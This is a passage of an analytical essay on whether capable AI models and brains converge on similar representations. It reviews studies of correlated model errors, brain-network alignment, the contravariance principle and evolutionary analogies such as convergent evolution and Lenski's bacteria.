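Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. This last result may offer some support for the convergence hypothesis, since it shows better models growing more alike, but getting the answer right can't explain a similarity in their mistakes.

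Some questions have a wrong answer that would tempt almost anyone. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. They measured shared failures on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, and used file compression to measure how alike the models' ordinary writing was. Shared failures still averaged 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.09 for the pairs whose writing was least alike.

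Their correction does not account for some questions being harder for every model. Two students who have never met will fail many of the same exam questions if those questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan adjusted for difficulty in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), and much of the correlation in both collections disappeared, while some of it became slightly negative.

This is the most serious challenge to the evidence for correlated errors, but Jo and colleagues demonstrate a weakness in it. They had to estimate each question's difficulty from the same models' answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the errors seemed almost unrelated, and the correlation appeared only as they added models from other companies. Similarity is therefore hardest to detect when all the models are similar, and Jo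 and colleagues could not tell whether the HELM models are independent or too alike for the test to work. The more varied HuggingFace models formed two clusters, which seemed to reflect who had built the models rather than what they were good at.

One way around the problem is to measure difficulty without using the models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli used their disagreement to measure difficulty. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. Shuffling each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty reduced it to 0.06, so difficulty for humans explains little of the correlation. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than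 one such case. By the formula, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, compared with 5.8 for human annotators. Questions can be hard for models without being hard for people, so Kohli's method may miss some shared difficulty.

The effective size also depends on what one measures. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth only about two independent votes when measured by right and wrong answers, but between four and seven people when measured by how varied their departures from human opinion were. No single correlation is right for every property. Correlated errors show that models from different companies are not necessarily independent, but they don't prove that the models also share goals or representations because of common ancestry.

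### The world as people record it

*An Ontology of Representations* (2026) applies this worry to the claim that networks are converging on reality. It accepts that existing networks converge, but argues that they do so because they learn from the human-scale world as humans record it.

People select the data that models learn from in two stages. They build cameras that record roughly the light human eyes can see and microphones that record roughly the sounds human ears can hear, and then they choose what to photograph, write about and keep. As in Søgaard's explanation, vision and language models have similar representations because both learn from these records. Combined with neural networks' shared bias toward simple solutions, this common source will lead the networks to similar representations whether or not those are the only good ones.

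The essay argues that even with more data, such as satellite images, medical scans and protein structures, human choices would still shape what a system learns, because people designed the instruments and chose where to point them. It also questions whether data from every scale would fit into one representation, because physics uses different concepts at different scales. For example, physicists can treat light as rays or as waves, but explaining the bright patterns where rays bunch together requires ideas from both. A system that learned only from cosmological data might organise the world around dark matter and have nothing that corresponds to a chair.

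The argument about selection convincingly explains *which* things networks represent, but less convincingly *how* they represent them. People decide to photograph dogs, but they don't decide that dogs have four legs and move as a unit, so a network may be picking up structure that was there before anyone took the picture. The argument from physics also has a gap, because even if physics needs several descriptions, capable systems might all converge on the same ones.

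The best reply to the essay comes from networks trained on data other than text and photographs. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared models of molecules, materials and proteins. The models differed in input type, architecture and training task, yet their representations were significantly aligned and became more alike as performance improved. Shared web text can't easily explain this alignment. Together with the partial agreement between vision and language models, it counts against the simplest version of the sceptical argument. But the scientific models are still neural networks, and scientists chose which molecules and quantities to record. The result supports the idea that matter has a structure that such networks tend to find. It doesn't show that the same holds for concepts such as "chair" or "promise", or for other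 kinds of learner.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* draws on the philosophy of mind to argue that agreement between models is not enough, by itself, to support strong conclusions about the nature of reality.

### Brains as a second sample

Brains offer a more independent comparison because they evolved, are made of different materials, and were not copied from transformers. Researchers show the same pictures or sentences to a person and a network, then try to predict the activity in each part of the person's brain from a weighted sum of the network's internal values.

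*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) reviews results from vision, hearing, touch, movement and language. Networks that are better at their task generally predict brain activity better. The order of their layers also tends to match the order in which brain areas process a signal. The best-known similarity is that both networks and brains have edge detectors in their early stages. Networks develop these even when they learn only to name the objects in photographs.

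The evidence from language is more mixed. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies and found that larger models usually match brains better. In one study, however, the advantage shrank or even reversed once the researchers accounted for larger models having more internal values from which to predict brain activity. In another, models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched brains almost as well as models trained on billions, even though the latter predicted text better. If models steadily converged with brains as they became more capable, the match should have improved more. People and language models have also learned from the same languages, so they are not fully independent. Rodents and zebrafish are more independent of the models, and networks have had some success in predicting their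 brain activity too.

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins have proposed the *contravariance principle* to explain why a brain and a network should agree. It holds that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has. They call one task harder than another if everything that solves the first also solves the second. Many simple devices can tell a circle from a square on a grey background, but far fewer systems can sort photographs into a thousand categories. Two systems that succeed at the harder task are therefore more likely to work in similar ways.

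As Cao and Yamins say, this definition makes the principle a tautology. We can't use it to work out how many solutions a real task has or how similar they are. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research on the "Rashomon effect", in which many equally accurate models make conflicting predictions about individual cases. The effect is common, so models that perform well can often still differ a lot.

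Yamins and Nayebi turn the principle into theorems. In the simplest networks they consider, each unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. This leaves a kink in the unit's output where it switches off, and a linear translation from one network to the other can't remove it. If two networks are linear translations of each other before and after negative values are replaced, and the kinks matter to the result, individual units must match.

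In the first theorem, a task's difficulty is m, the smallest number of units that a layer must use to solve it. If the layer has d units, at least a share m/d of them must match units in the other network. For example, if the task needs 800 units and the layer has 1,000, at least 80% must match. A second theorem covers *minimal* networks, which have no redundant units. If two such networks match at their last layer, they also match at every earlier layer, with rare exceptions.

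Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks. They acknowledge that nobody has established whether real networks or brains are minimal, or whether training avoids the exceptions. They think large models may be closer to minimal than they look, because performance keeps improving as developers make them bigger, which suggests that the extra units are useful. This argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A commenter on *An Ontology of Representations* described how the amount of training text can change what a network learns. A network trained on a small body of text memorised it and learned nothing that transferred. When the same network had too much text to memorise, it learned concepts that it could apply to new novels.

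The theorems also compare networks of the same general kind on the same task. The Platonic hypothesis is about different tasks in the same world, and a claim about every capable system would also have to cover machines that aren't neural networks.

### Replaying the tape of life

Biologists have also long disagreed about whether shared features are inevitable. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life about 500 million years, to the time of the animals preserved in the Burgess Shale fossil bed, and letting it run again. He argued that luck decided which of these lineages survived, and that a second run would almost certainly not produce anything like us.

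Simon Conway Morris, whose work on those fossils Gould had praised, disagreed. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he collected hundreds of cases in which separate lineages evolved similar traits. Octopuses and vertebrates both have camera-like eyes, and bats and dolphins both find their prey by echo. Conway Morris concluded that evolution has few good solutions and that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable.

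Both could be partly right, because Gould was mainly concerned with which lineages survive and Conway Morris with which features appear. Experiments give each of them some support. Since 1988, Richard Lenski's laboratory has grown twelve populations of bacteria from one ancestor under the same conditions. All twelve evolved to grow faster, but after more than 30,000 generations only one had evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. When the researchers restarted that population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again only if they began from generation 20,000 or later. The ability depended on earlier mutations that the other populations may never have had.

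Even separate lineages are not perfectly independent. Octopus and vertebrate eyes evolved separately, but *Pax6*, a gene inherited from their common ancestor, controls the development of both. The gene has changed so little that the mouse version can make a fruit fly grow extra eyes.

Flight shows how far such a sample can mislead. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats evolved powered flight separately, and all of them flap their wings, but aeroplanes fly without flapping. Four independent cases give a 95% upper bound of about 53% on the share of exceptions, so a naturalist in 1850 should have been cautious about concluding that flapping was necessary. Even a hundred flying lineages would not have helped much, because aeroplanes didn't come from the population that the naturalist was sampling. Engineers built them with propellers and jet engines, which evolution never produced. Flying animals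 and aeroplanes do all push air downwards to stay up, and physics explains why they must.

### Which observations would help most?

The most informative systems would be highly capable but otherwise as different as possible from existing models. A few partial examples exist.

AlphaZero became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Researchers later found many human chess concepts in its internal values, such as which side has more material. They also found ideas that went beyond human play, and taught some of them to grandmasters. The shared concepts can't have come from human games, so this is some of the best evidence that a task can force different systems to learn the same concepts. But the rules of chess define the whole task, and most real-world tasks are much less clearly defined. The network that learned planetary orbits without finding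 Newton's force also suggests that a system can perform a task well without learning the concepts humans use for it.

Jo and colleagues trained 57 small models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, including 40 random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The forests' errors looked independent when analysed alone, but comparing them with other types of model showed that the forests shared errors. This suggests that a method can give all the systems it produces common properties, which may only be visible in comparison with systems built by other methods. These models are far too simple to settle anything about advanced AI. The language models with the broadest abilities all use similar methods, so comparing them only with each other could miss properties that come from those methods.

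Researchers can also choose better samples from the models they already have. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. This raised the panels' effective size by 25% to 56% and slightly improved their accuracy. The models they removed were among the strongest, but mostly duplicated each other. Testing a universal claim only on the top models on a leaderboard has the same problem of duplication.

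A more direct way to test a universal claim is to try to build a capable system that lacks the property. If the property is necessary for some level of capability, then removing it should bring performance below that level, however engineers retrain or redesign the system. One success would refute the claim. Repeated failures by people using very different methods would support it more than another hundred models that have the property because nobody tried to leave it out.
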